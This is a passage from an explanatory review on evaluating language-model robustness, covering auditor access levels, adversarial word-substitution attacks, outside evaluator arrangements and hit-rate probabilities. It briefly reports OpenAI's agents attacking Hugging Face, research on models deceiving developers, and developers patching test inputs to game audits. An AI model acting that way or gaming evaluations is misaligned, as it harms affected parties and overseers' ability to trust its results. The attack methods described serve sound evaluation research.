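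Casper and colleagues count the same fact against black-box access, since an evaluator who sees only the whole system cannot tell which part prevented the failures. If the company later removes the spell-checker, the failure rate goes from 6% back to 30%, and the evaluator could not have predicted this from the black-box result. Both observations are right: a black-box test of the full system measures the failure rate for today's customers, and a separate test of the model measures the rate if the spell-checker fails or somebody finds a way around it.

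Black-box tests also match what most users can do, and the same test works on any model that takes the same kind of input. Cen and Alur discuss a New York City law that requires an independent bias audit of an automated hiring tool within the year before its use. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. This calculation needs only the tool's outputs, so it stays the same when the vendor replaces the tool's model. Similarly, Romanou and colleagues could put the same typos into questions for commercial and open models.

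However, Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows a standard test can correct the model's answers on the test inputs without fixing the underlying fault. Keeping the inputs secret, or drawing new ones from a published distribution, makes this harder.

The last reason is secrecy. Cen and Alur point out that the more access auditors have, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system, which could hurt the company's business or help people exploit the system's weaknesses. Companies have made the same argument. In 2021, Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

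Casper and colleagues respond to the security worry by arguing that auditors can work on weights without taking them away. A developer could run the auditor's computations on its own servers through an interface, or host auditors in a secure room on site. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. They also argue that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. However, some interface outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and Casper and colleagues call the design of a safe and flexible interface an open problem.

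The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum and say that auditors often need more, such as the probabilities behind an answer. Casper and colleagues want more access when an audit has to be more rigorous. They still disagree about which access should be the default. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because audits that cover many systems cannot adapt to the details of each.

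### Can white-box access make a model look more robust?

A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and do what a black-box attacker would do. If both attackers use the best procedure available to them, a model's accuracy should therefore never be higher under a white-box attack than under a black-box attack.

To state this precisely, fix the model, the inputs and the allowed edits. Let S_black be the set of attack procedures that the black-box attacker could carry out and S_white the set that the white-box attacker could carry out. Let A(s) be the model's accuracy after procedure s. The best attack at each level of access leaves an accuracy of

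A*_black = the smallest A(s) for s in S_black

A*_white = the smallest A(s) for s in S_white

If every procedure in S_black is also in S_white, the second minimum is taken over a larger set, so

R ≤ A*_white ≤ A*_black

Here R is worst-case robustness. It does not depend on access, because access affects only how soon an attacker finds a damaging edit, not whether one exists. The three quantities are equal if both attackers have unlimited time and queries and the model always gives the same answer to the same text.

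The inequality applies to ideal attacks, but evaluators run imperfect ones. Suppose R is 20% and the best possible black-box attack with 100 queries leaves an accuracy of 30%. An evaluator runs a gradient attack, which leaves 45%, and a black-box search, which leaves 35%. The measured order is the reverse of the ideal one because the gradient attack missed more of the damaging edits than the black-box search did. This is consistent with the inequality, since each measured accuracy is above the ideal value for its level of access.

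The film review shows how this can happen. Suppose the budget is one edit and only one of the 100 allowed versions, the one with "touching" in place of "moving", flips the label. In the earlier example, the estimate from the gradient was larger for "stirring" than for "touching". A white-box evaluator could try all 100 versions, but one who tests only the candidate with the highest estimate will try "stirring", see no change and record the model as robust on this review. A black-box evaluator who tries all 100 versions will find the failure.

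A white-box evaluator can prevent this reversal by also running the black-box attacks and counting an input as robust only if it survives every attack. If the gradient attack breaks 55 of 100 reviews, the black-box search breaks 65, and together they break 72, the evaluator should report 28% accuracy. When a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack with the same budget, the most likely explanation is that the white-box attack needs improvement.

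The premise that S_white contains S_black can also fail, since it holds only if the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can. A thief with the weights of a large model but little hardware might manage 200 runs, while a customer of the same model sends 100,000 queries. The two attackers must also face the same target. Someone who has the model but not the filter in front of it cannot check which edits the filter would catch, whereas a customer can check by sending queries. An evaluation that compares levels of access should therefore keep the edits, budgets, model version and surrounding system the same.

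### Do defences against white-box attacks also stop black-box attacks?

The inequality compares two attacks on one model, so it doesn't determine whether the model that is most accurate under white-box attack is also most accurate under black-box attack. For example, one model could keep 60% accuracy under white-box attack and 70% under black-box attack, while another keeps 50% and 90%. Both satisfy the inequality, but the first model ranks higher only under white-box attack.

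Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) studied this for image classifiers in *RobustBlack*. They used 5,000 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection and let each attack change every pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 255. In their first experiment, they ran 13 black-box attacks on two versions of the ResNet50 network, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model with gradients during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. Three recent attacks, LGV, TREMBA and BASES, succeeded on about 90%, 90% and 81% of images against the ordinary version. No attack reached 17% against the adversarially trained version. The difference in training probably explains this gap, since both versions had the same architecture.

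They then took nine defended models from a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of mostly white-box attacks. The table gives success rates against four of them. Square uses only queries to the target, TREMBA combines queries with surrogates, and LGV uses only a surrogate.

| Target model | AutoAttack | Square | TREMBA | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.06% | 2.27% |
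| WideResNet50 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.22% | 2.58% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.34% | 0.92% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.25% | 1.03% |

AutoAttack does the most damage to every model, as expected from the inclusion argument. It has a built-in advantage because it includes a version of Square. Models that resist AutoAttack better also tend to resist the black-box attacks better, although the gains in black-box resistance nearly stop among the strongest models. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-L differ by two percentage points under AutoAttack but only a quarter of a point under Square. The stronger models were also larger and had more elaborate training, so this comparison doesn't show which of their features helped.

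The one exception was the defence ranked second on the leaderboard, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It did worse than older, lower-ranked models against seven of the black-box attacks. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network caused this. Most black-box attackers prepare their images on ordinary surrogates, and those images may transfer well to an ordinary component. An evaluator who had only the leaderboard would have picked the wrong model for a setting in which attackers use ordinary surrogates.

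The choice of surrogate strongly affected the results. Against Swin-L, a robust model, BASES succeeded on 1.26% of images when the surrogates were ordinary models and on 12.55% when they included robust ones. Another attack, GHOST, went from 0.53% to 8.16%. Against an ordinary target, robust surrogates instead lowered the success rate by about 35 percentage points on average. A low success rate for a transfer attack may therefore reflect an unsuitable surrogate rather than a robust target. A developer who publishes a robust model also gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking other robust models.

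These results make white-box robustness a reasonable but imperfect guide to black-box robustness for images. They may not hold for text, where gradients are less useful for finding attacks and a model may withstand a white-box attack only because the attack is weak.

### Weak attacks and changing models

Two position papers from early 2025 argue that this is the normal situation for language models. Schwinn and colleagues write that white-box attacks could generally break any undefended image classifier, whatever its size, so a classifier that resisted them was probably robust. But automatic attacks on language models, even undefended ones, typically succeed well below 100% of the time. People trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards by hand still do better than the algorithms, and researchers who combined human designs with automatic optimisation came close to 100%. Evaluations that rely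 on automatic attacks alone have therefore probably overestimated robustness.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, reach the same conclusion. They point out that gradients are hard to use on text and that many successful attacks depend on qualities of a conversation that are hard to express as a loss.

A familiar way to check an attack on an image model is to remove the limit on how much the attack can change the image. It should then always succeed, because it can replace the image with a different one, so a failure means the attack contains a mistake. Schwinn and colleagues point out that even unlimited automatic attacks often fail on chatbots. An evaluator who sees such a failure cannot tell whether the model is robust or the attack is faulty.

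Both papers are mainly about harmful replies from chatbots, where almost any input is allowed and whether an attack succeeded is a matter of judgement. Word substitution in a labelled review is easier to evaluate because the correct answer is known and, with a small edit budget, the evaluator can sometimes run the model on every allowed version of the review. The weakness of automatic attacks matters more as the texts and budgets grow.

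Another problem with black-box tests of commercial models is that the models change. Rando and colleagues note that providers update many closed models without announcing it, so nobody can be sure which version an evaluator tested, or repeat the test later. Cen and Alur write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only for the version tested, and only if the provider treats the auditor's queries like everyone else's. Schwinn and colleagues give an example from 2023, when researchers showed that inputs optimised on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones. Some providers soon updated their models to resist those inputs, but outsiders could not tell whether the models had become more robust or the providers had only added a filter.

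Open models don't remove the problem entirely. Two groups can run the same attack on the same weights and get different results because they split the text into tokens differently, stored the weights at different precision or used different versions of a software library. But they can find the difference and correct it. For this reason, Schwinn and colleagues want academic researchers to concentrate on open models, and they ask companies to offer interfaces where model versions stay fixed for a guaranteed period.

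They also give the best argument against their own advice, which is that a simplified test can create a false sense of security. People found some serious weaknesses in commercial chatbots only by trying simple rewordings on the real systems. Input and output filters have also become one of the more effective protections, and an evaluator who studies only open weights will not see them.

Rando and colleagues suggest deciding between the two by the aim of the research, which can be to expose weaknesses in real systems or to advance scientific understanding. Researchers should state which aim they have. To find out whether a particular service is safe to use now, the evaluator should test the deployed system, including its filters, against attackers with the same access as its customers. To compare defences or explain why models fail, it is better to use white-box attacks on a fixed open model,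 and to add the strongest black-box attacks in case there are weaknesses that gradient-based attacks fail to find.

### What access outside evaluators have had

Evaluators often take whatever access the developer grants. Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that, as far as they could tell from public information, outside audits of the leading commercial models had involved only black-box access and limited documentation. Some developers later worked more closely with outside evaluators on particular projects. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, helped OpenAI stress-test training meant to prevent this, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

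In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with such access. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, involving four organisations.

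| Company | Evaluator | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
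| OpenAI | METR | Study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with saved versions of the model and monitoring records |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training |

Employee-like access differs from white-box access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists the model's architecture among the things that METR may not see, along with customer data and legally privileged information. OpenAI's offer, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes source code, training data and "model checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved during training. An evaluator may be able to query a checkpoint without inspecting its weights. Goodfire's work is the clearest case of white-box access, because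 analysing a model's internals requires it. Much of the rest is what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which can help an evaluator decide what to test but does not supply gradients. The assessments also concern alignment and safeguards, and a typo or synonym test would be at most a small part of them.

Critics think OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the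 choice of evaluators and the company's decision to act without being forced to, but concludes that the access is not what Altman pledged.

An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access, because readers can interpret a result only if they know what the evaluator could see. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio needs approval before it publishes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for its own staff.

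All of these arrangements are voluntary, but the European Commission also has legal powers. Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the provider complies with the law when the provider's documents do not settle this. It may appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can impose these fines. Article 92 does not mention weights or gradients, so whether "other technical means" covers them may depend on what the Commission requests and what providers contest.

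## How often random selection misses the words that matter

The chance that random selection edits a model-critical word depends only on the length of the text, the number of critical words and the number of edits. The examples below use invented word counts and failure rates, so the resulting percentages are only illustrative.

### The chance of a miss

Let n be the number of words in the text, c the number of model-critical words and k the number of edits. The evaluator picks k different positions, and every set of k positions is equally likely. There are C(n, k) such sets, where C(n, k) = n! ÷ (k! (n − k)!). A set misses if all its positions are among the n − c non-critical words, and there are C(n − c, k) sets like that. So

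probability of a miss = C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

The hit rate h is one minus this. In the film review, n is 20 and c is 2 ("moving" and "beautifully"). With three edits, 816 of the 1,140 possible sets (71.6%) miss both words, so the hit rate is 28.4%. Only 18 sets (1.6%) include both words.

The order in which the evaluator picks the words does not matter. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives 1,860,480 as the number of ways to hide five words of a 20-word text, but that figure counts each set 120 times, once for every order, so there are 15,504 different sets.

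Editing more words raises the hit rate, but slowly. Chan and colleagues test edit rates of 5% and 30%. In the 20-word film review, these would mean editing one word and six words, with hit rates of 10% and 52.1%. To hit a critical word in at least 95% of draws, an evaluator would have to edit 16 words, which would leave little of the original review.

If a test instead edits each word independently with probability p, as the typo tests by Romanou and colleagues do, it misses all c critical words with probability (1 − p)^c, whatever the length of the text. With their default p of 0.5, the hit rate for a text with two critical words is 75%.

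The formula for a miss also appears in research on defences, where the designer wants a miss. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, protect an image classifier by hiding all but a few random pixels, classifying what is left, and taking a majority vote over many repetitions. Suppose 45 of an image's 784 pixels stay visible each time and an attacker has altered eight. About 62% of the random selections contain none of the altered pixels, so the attacker can change at most 38% of the votes. If the correct label had more than 88% of the votes before the attack, it keeps its majority however the attacker altered those eight pixels.

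Zeng and colleagues adapted the method to text by hiding random words, and *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did the same for models that rank search results. These defences work because a small random sample of a text usually leaves out the few words that an attacker changed. For the same reason, an evaluator who edits a small random sample of words usually misses the few that the model relies on.

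### What the failure rate measures

Let q_c be the model's failure rate when the edits hit at least one critical word, and q_n its failure rate when they hit none. Every draw is either a hit or a miss, so

observed failure rate = h × q_c + (1 − h) × q_n

Suppose Model A and Model B both rely on "moving" and "beautifully", and both fail 2% of the time when the edits miss. Model A fails on 80% of hits and Model B on 40%. With three random edits,

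Model A: 0.284 × 80% + 0.716 × 2% = 24.2%

Model B: 0.284 × 40% + 0.716 × 2% = 12.8%

The 40-point difference between the models shrinks to about 11 points because the measured difference is only h times the difference in q_c. Even a model that failed on every hit would have a failure rate of 29.9%, which an evaluator reporting accuracy would present as staying right 70% of the time. If the evaluator first ranked the words well, nearly every edited review would contain a hit, and the two models would score close to 80% and 40%.

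A smaller difference is also harder to tell from chance. An evaluator who makes one random draw per review, separately for each model, would need about nine times as many reviews to distinguish Model A from Model B as they would if the edits always changed words that matter.

Models with different weaknesses can get the same score. If Model C fails on 60% of hits and 10% of misses, its observed failure rate is 24.2%, the same as Model A's. The equal scores are fair if the edits imitate typos that fall at random, but an attacker who knew which words to edit would succeed more often against Model A. The evaluator would need to estimate q_c separately to detect that difference.

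Zeng and colleagues use a similar product of probabilities in their defence. If a copy of the text hides all the words the attacker changed, it is the same before and after the attack, so its vote cannot change. The correct label can lose votes only from the other copies, and only where it had those votes to begin with. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiply the probability that a copy shows at least one altered word by the probability that the same copy, before the attack, gets the correct label. Levine and Feizi use only the first probability, which allows for a larger loss of votes and gives a weaker guarantee.

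### Longer texts

If a review has 100 words but still only two critical ones, three random edits change at least one critical word in 5.9% of draws. Model A's failure rate falls from 24.2% to 6.6%, although the model is as fragile as before. The table shows how the result depends on whether the numbers of edits and critical words grow with the text. All its values are illustrative.

| Words in text | Critical words | Edits | Hit rate | Model A fails | Model B fails |
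|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 28.4% | 24.2% | 12.8% |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 5.9% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 2 | 15 | 27.9% | 23.7% | 12.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 27.3% | 23.3% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 81.9% | 65.9% | 33.1% |

An evaluator who edits three words per text could conclude that Model A is almost four times as robust on a dataset of long reviews as on one of short reviews. Editing 15% of the words in each text removes the difference, but only if long reviews have no more critical words than short ones. If the number of critical words grows in proportion to length, editing 15% of the words makes the long reviews look far more fragile, while editing three words per text gives nearly equal scores.

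Targeted attacks offer some evidence about which case is more realistic. *TextBugger* (2018), an attack that misspells or replaces important words, changed about ten words (4.9%) in film reviews averaging 216 words and about two (7%) in reviews averaging 32. Jin and colleagues changed 5.1% of the words in long film reviews, 10.6% in Yelp reviews and 18.0% in a dataset of short sentence pairs. Longer texts seem to need more edits, but to a smaller share of their words. If critical words follow the same pattern, neither a fixed number nor a fixed share of edits will give equal hit rates across text lengths. This is weak evidence, because the target models differed between some of the datasets, and an attack may change several words when no single one would have been enough.

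Longer texts may also actually be more robust. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses brute force to check whether any change to a single character would make a classifier fail. On one dataset, the texts that passed averaged 248 characters and the others averaged 221. On another, the averages were 110 and 93. Random selection cannot explain these differences, because the check tries every single-character change. The paper's explanation is that one character usually matters less to the meaning of a longer text.

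A lower failure rate on long texts can therefore come from fewer hits, from a model that withstands hits better, or from both. In addition, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) found that an edit's effect on a model's output was harder to detect when the input was longer. An evaluator who compares datasets should at least report the length of each text and the number of edits made to it, and estimate the hit rates if possible.

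### Repeated draws

Random selection finds critical words more reliably if the evaluator edits the same text several times, starting from the original each time. If m draws are independent, the probability that at least one hits is

1 − (1 − h)^m

With three edits per draw, ten draws on the film review have a 96.5% chance (1 − 0.716¹⁰) of selecting a critical word at least once, and nine draws are enough to pass 95%. For the 100-word review with two critical words, the chance after ten draws is only 45.8%, and passing 95% takes 49 draws.

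The failure rate depends heavily on how the evaluator combines the ten results. The expected average over ten draws is still 24.2% for Model A and 12.8% for Model B. Repetition makes the average more precise, but it doesn't change each draw's chance of a hit. If the evaluator instead counts a review as failed when any of its ten versions fails, and each draw fails independently, the rates rise to 93.7% and 74.6%.

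The second score is closer to worst-case robustness, but it depends on the number of draws and on how failures are spread across reviews, which the average does not measure. Suppose that reviews fail only on hits, and that every review fails on 80% of its hits, depending on the randomly chosen replacement word. The average failure rate is then 22.7%, and 92.4% of reviews fail at least once in ten draws. Now suppose instead that 80% of the reviews fail on every hit and the other 20% never fail. The average is still 22.7%, but only 77.2% of reviews fail at least once in ten draws, and that share cannot exceed 80% with any number of draws.

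An evaluator who reports the worst result from several random draws should therefore say how many draws there were. Comparing one model's worst result from ten draws with another model's average would be a mistake, even if both tests used the same edits.

### When the critical words vary

The calculations so far assume that c is the same for every text and every model. If c varies between texts, the average hit rate is usually lower than the rate calculated from the average c. For example, if half the reviews have no critical words and the other half have four, the average is still two, but the average hit rate with three edits is 25.4% instead of 28.4%.

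Variation between models has a larger effect on comparisons. In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) studied which words matter in short instructions, such as "Let's think step-by-step", that users add to a question to improve the answer. They deleted each word or replaced it with synonyms or related words, then tested whether the answers changed more than they did between repeated runs of the original instruction. On one set of questions, "Let's think step-by-step" had one significant word for each of GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, and two or three for the open models Mixtral and Llama 2.

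If "step-by-step" counts as one word, the instruction has three words, so a single random edit would change a significant word a third of the time for the two GPT models and at least two thirds of the time for the open models. The open models could then fail more often even if they handled each such change as well as the GPT models. That would be a real difference in robustness to random edits, but it would come from how many words each model relies on.

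The code a model writes can depend on a single word in a long prompt. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six models on programming tasks and found that hiding one descriptive function name lowered the share of programs that passed their tests by up to 20 percentage points. In a 100-word prompt, three random edits would reach that name 3% of the time. A 20-point drop in those cases would lower the average pass rate by 0.6 points, which an evaluator could easily mistake for noise.

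The critical words can also change when the rest of the prompt does. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how groups of words in multiple-choice questions affected a model's score for the correct answer, before and after a trivial change to the surrounding template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". When the change altered the model's answer, about half of the important effects reversed direction, and fewer than 7% kept both their direction and roughly their size. Many effects were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

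If a new template makes two different words critical, three random edits still have a 28.4% chance of changing at least one of them, because every position is equally likely to be chosen. Such a change is a bigger problem for an evaluator who ranks the words under one template and reuses the ranking under another.

Critical words also differ in strength. Suppose Model A fails on 95% of reviews when the evaluator edits only "moving" and on 65% when the evaluator edits only "beautifully". Random selection picks each equally often, so the average is still 80%, but it doesn't show which word matters more. q_c can also change with the edit budget, because random selection edits both words more often when the budget is larger. If each critical word caused a failure 80% of the time independently of the other, q_c would be about 81% with three edits and 85% with ten, so a q_c measured at one budget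 may not apply at another.

### When words matter together

The formula counts a draw as a hit if it includes any critical word, which assumes that changing one is enough. A model's response to one word often depends on others. In "He is a green hand", an example from Qin and colleagues, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. Changing either word destroys the phrase, so a model that depends on it has two critical words and the formula still applies. If the model depends on a four-word phrase in a 20-word text, and changing any of the four words makes it fail, three random edits hit the phrase 50.9% of the time.

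Words that duplicate each other have the opposite effect. Suppose Model A can recognise the film review as positive from either "moving" or "beautifully" alone, so it fails only if the evaluator edits both. Three random edits include both words in 1.6% of draws. If Model A failed on 80% of those draws and 2% of the rest, its observed failure rate would be 3.2%. An evaluator who knew to edit both words would see it fail 80% of the time.

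Two edits can also cancel each other out. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Hiding "never" turns a sentiment classifier's score from positive to negative. Replacing "never" with "always", or "fails" with "manages", makes the sentence negative, but making both replacements makes it positive again. The correct answer changes here too, so the example shows only that changing two important words need not have more effect than changing one.

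It is unclear how common such cases are. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found that language models' predictions depended mainly on a small number of strong effects, most involving few words. *ProxySPEX* (2025) found that when several parts of an input have a joint effect, smaller groups of those parts usually have effects too. If so, editing one word of an important group will often change the model's score somewhat, and groups that matter only as a whole should be less common. But these studies mostly measured how hiding parts of the input changed a score. Such a change may be too small to flip a label, and replacing a word with a synonym may have less effect than hiding it.

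The formula is least useful when many small effects add up. Suppose the model's score for "positive" starts at 0.80 and falls by 0.07 for each edit to any of ten particular words, while edits to the other ten don't change it. The label flips below 0.50, which takes five of those edits. No word is model-critical, because no single edit is likely to change the output. With c = 0 the hit rate is zero, so every failure counts towards q_n, which is no longer a small constant.

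In this example, an evaluator who makes three edits will never see a failure. Five random edits flip the label in 1.6% of draws, and ten flip it in 67.2%. An evaluator who could find the ten words would flip it every time with five edits. With two ordinary critical words, the hit rate would rise only from 44.7% with five random edits to 76.3% with ten. A failure rate that stays near zero and then climbs steeply as the budget grows is a sign that the edits work together.

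*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) applied four kinds of typing error to the same statements. No kind lowered the models' performance by more than 40% on its own, but applying all four in sequence left them almost unable to understand the text. The combined test also made more edits, so the result doesn't show whether the kinds of error reinforced one another or the models failed once there were enough errors of any kind. Testing each kind alone with as many edits as the combined test would help separate the two explanations.

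## Random and targeted edits compared in experiments

In 2019, Jin and colleagues tested how much TextFooler benefits from ranking words by the effect of deleting them. They ran the attack on BERT with words selected at random instead, editing the same share of words and choosing replacements in the same way. They used film reviews (MR), news stories sorted into four topics (AG), and SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

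| Dataset | Share of words edited | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after ranked edits | Accuracy after random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 16.7% | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| AG | 22.0% | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| SNLI | 18.5% | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

Assuming no wrong answer became right, the ranked edits flipped 87% of the correct answers on film reviews, 87% on news stories and 96% on sentence pairs. The random edits flipped 21%, 14% and 34%. They flipped the smallest share on news stories, even though news stories had the largest share of words edited. A story about sport may contain so many words that reveal its topic that a few random edits leave enough of them to identify it.

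The design of the experiment may exaggerate the effect of the ranking. TextFooler stops when the label flips, so 16.7% is an average over reviews that needed one edit and reviews that needed many. Jin and colleagues do not say whether the random version made as many edits to each review as the ranked version had, or edited about 16.7% of every review. If it edited the same share of every review, it made more edits than necessary on easy reviews and too few on hard ones.

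It is also unclear whether the random version could edit function words such as "the". Jin and colleagues describe the filter for these words as part of the ranking step, which the random version omits, but their algorithm lists it under the replacement step, which the random version keeps. If only the film review's 12 content words can be edited, the hit rate for three random edits rises from 28.4% to 45.5%. Still, these details probably can't explain the gap of 55 to 68 percentage points in accuracy between the two versions.

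### Attacks with no limit on the number of edits

A year later, Yoo and colleagues found much smaller differences. Their attack goes through the words in a given order and replaces each with the option that most lowers the correct label's score. It stops when the label flips or no eligible words remain. They ordered the words by the effect of deleting each one, by the size of the gradient or at random, and no version could edit function words or change a word twice. The table gives success rates against BERT, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

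| Texts | Source of replacements | Deletion | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Word vectors | 33.7% (189) | 33.2% (55) | 29.9% (61) |
| Yelp reviews | HowNet | 91.9% (364) | 77.6% (189) | 72.3% (279) |
| Yelp reviews | WordNet | 54.3% (238) | 53.7% (94) | 53.9% (118) |
| Film reviews | Word vectors | 17.0% (29) | 19.8% (14) | 17.6% (12) |
| Film reviews | HowNet | 53.6% (59) | 56.6% (46) | 48.8% (49) |
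| Film reviews | WordNet | 54.0% (40) | 53.4% (24) | 53.4% (24) |
| SNLI | Word vectors | 18.5% (22) | 18.8% (5) | 18.3% (5) |
| SNLI | HowNet | 84.8% (47) | 68.4% (25) | 82.6% (30) |
| SNLI | WordNet | 46.7% (30) | 46.9% (10) | 46.2% (11) |

They ran six more comparisons on an LSTM, an older type of neural network. Across all 15 comparisons, deletion did better than random order in 14, but its median advantage was only 1.7 percentage points. Its largest advantage was 19.6 points, on Yelp reviews with replacements from HowNet. Deletion lost the remaining comparison by three film reviews out of 500.

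Ordering words by gradient was less dependable. It beat random order in 12 of the 15 comparisons, usually by a few points, but lost by 14 points on SNLI with replacements from HowNet. A lack of permitted replacements in the gradient's direction might make the ranking no better than chance, but it would not explain such a large loss. Ranking words by deletion did at least as well as the gradient in nine comparisons, and ranking them by replacing each with an "unknown word" token did so in 12. In these tests, access to the weights gave no consistent advantage in choosing which words to edit.

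Random order saves queries because it needs no ranking. On Yelp reviews with word-vector replacements, successful attacks averaged 61 queries in random order and 189 in deletion order. Ranking the film review's 20 words by deletion takes 20 queries, enough for an evaluator using random order to try five replacements for each of four words. Yoo and colleagues found that random order therefore broke more texts than deletion order when the query budget was very small, but broke fewer as the budget grew. The averages in the table exclude queries spent on texts that each method failed to break.

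Jin and colleagues report query counts only for the ranked attack, which averaged 357 queries on news stories and 60 on sentence pairs. Skipping the ranking would have saved about 44 queries per news story, since the stories averaged 43 words.

### How the edit budget affects the comparison

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers about whether ranking matters may come from how many edits each allowed. Suppose an evaluator attacks the film review by editing only its 12 content words. With a perfect ranking, the evaluator edits "moving" first. In random order, the evaluator needs 4.3 edits on average to reach either "moving" or "beautifully". The chance of reaching at least one of them is 45.5% after three edits, 77.3% after six, and 100% if all 12 words can be edited.

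Ranking therefore greatly affects how soon an attack succeeds, but may have little effect on whether it eventually succeeds. Jin and colleagues limited the random version to the share of words that the ranked version had needed, so it could make few unhelpful edits. Yoo and colleagues let the random version continue, so it could still succeed after poor early choices.

Continuing changed more of the text, which the success rates don't measure. On texts where every method succeeded, random order changed 4% to 46% more words in BERT's inputs than deletion order did. The largest difference was on Yelp reviews with HowNet replacements, where random order changed 7.5% of the words and deletion order changed 5.1%. Random order also made those reviews less natural. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, rose by 75% with random order and 46% with deletion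 order. The difference could be larger on harder texts, since these were easy enough for every method to succeed.

However, an unlimited number of edits does not fully explain the results of Yoo and colleagues. On SNLI with HowNet replacements, random order succeeded on 82.6% of texts and gradient order on 68.4%. All orders would break exactly the same texts if the attack could edit every eligible word and each word's best replacement always lowered the score by the same amount, regardless of the other edits.

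The rules on similarity may be part of the reason. Yoo and colleagues required the whole edited text to have an automatic similarity score of at least 0.9 against the original. Each edit can use up some of the permitted difference, so an attack that starts by changing "film" and "slowly" may be unable to change "moving" without breaking the rule. A similarity threshold can thus limit the number of edits even when the evaluator sets no limit on how many words may change.

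The best replacement for one word can also depend on earlier edits. A bad order could also end an attack early if Yoo and colleagues' program followed their pseudocode, which stops the search at the first word with no permitted replacement. However, they describe the attack as continuing through all the words. They did not test any of these explanations.

The papers also differ in how close a replacement had to be to the original word. Both used word vectors designed to bring synonyms together, but Jin and colleagues required a similarity of 0.7 between the two words and Yoo and colleagues required 0.9. TextFooler flipped about 87% of BERT's correct answers on film reviews with the looser rule. Under the stricter rules, deletion order succeeded on 17.0% of film reviews and the most thorough searches on 21.8%.

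When so few reviews have a damaging edit that the rules permit, no ranking can do much better than random order, which reached 17.6%, about four fifths of the best result. The edit budget and the strictness of the rules both changed between the papers, so their results are not enough to separate the two effects. An experiment to separate them would have to vary the number of edits while keeping the permitted replacements the same.

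### Rankings that do no better than chance

Chrabąszcz and colleagues varied the number of edited words from one to ten in their study of Polish. They trained three small classifiers, PolBERT, HerBERT and a Polish version of RoBERTa, on tasks such as rating reviews and finding unfair contract clauses. They ranked the words in six ways and applied ten kinds of edit, most of them typing errors. Every ranking gets the same number of attempts because their method does not query the classifier for a better replacement or stop when the label flips.

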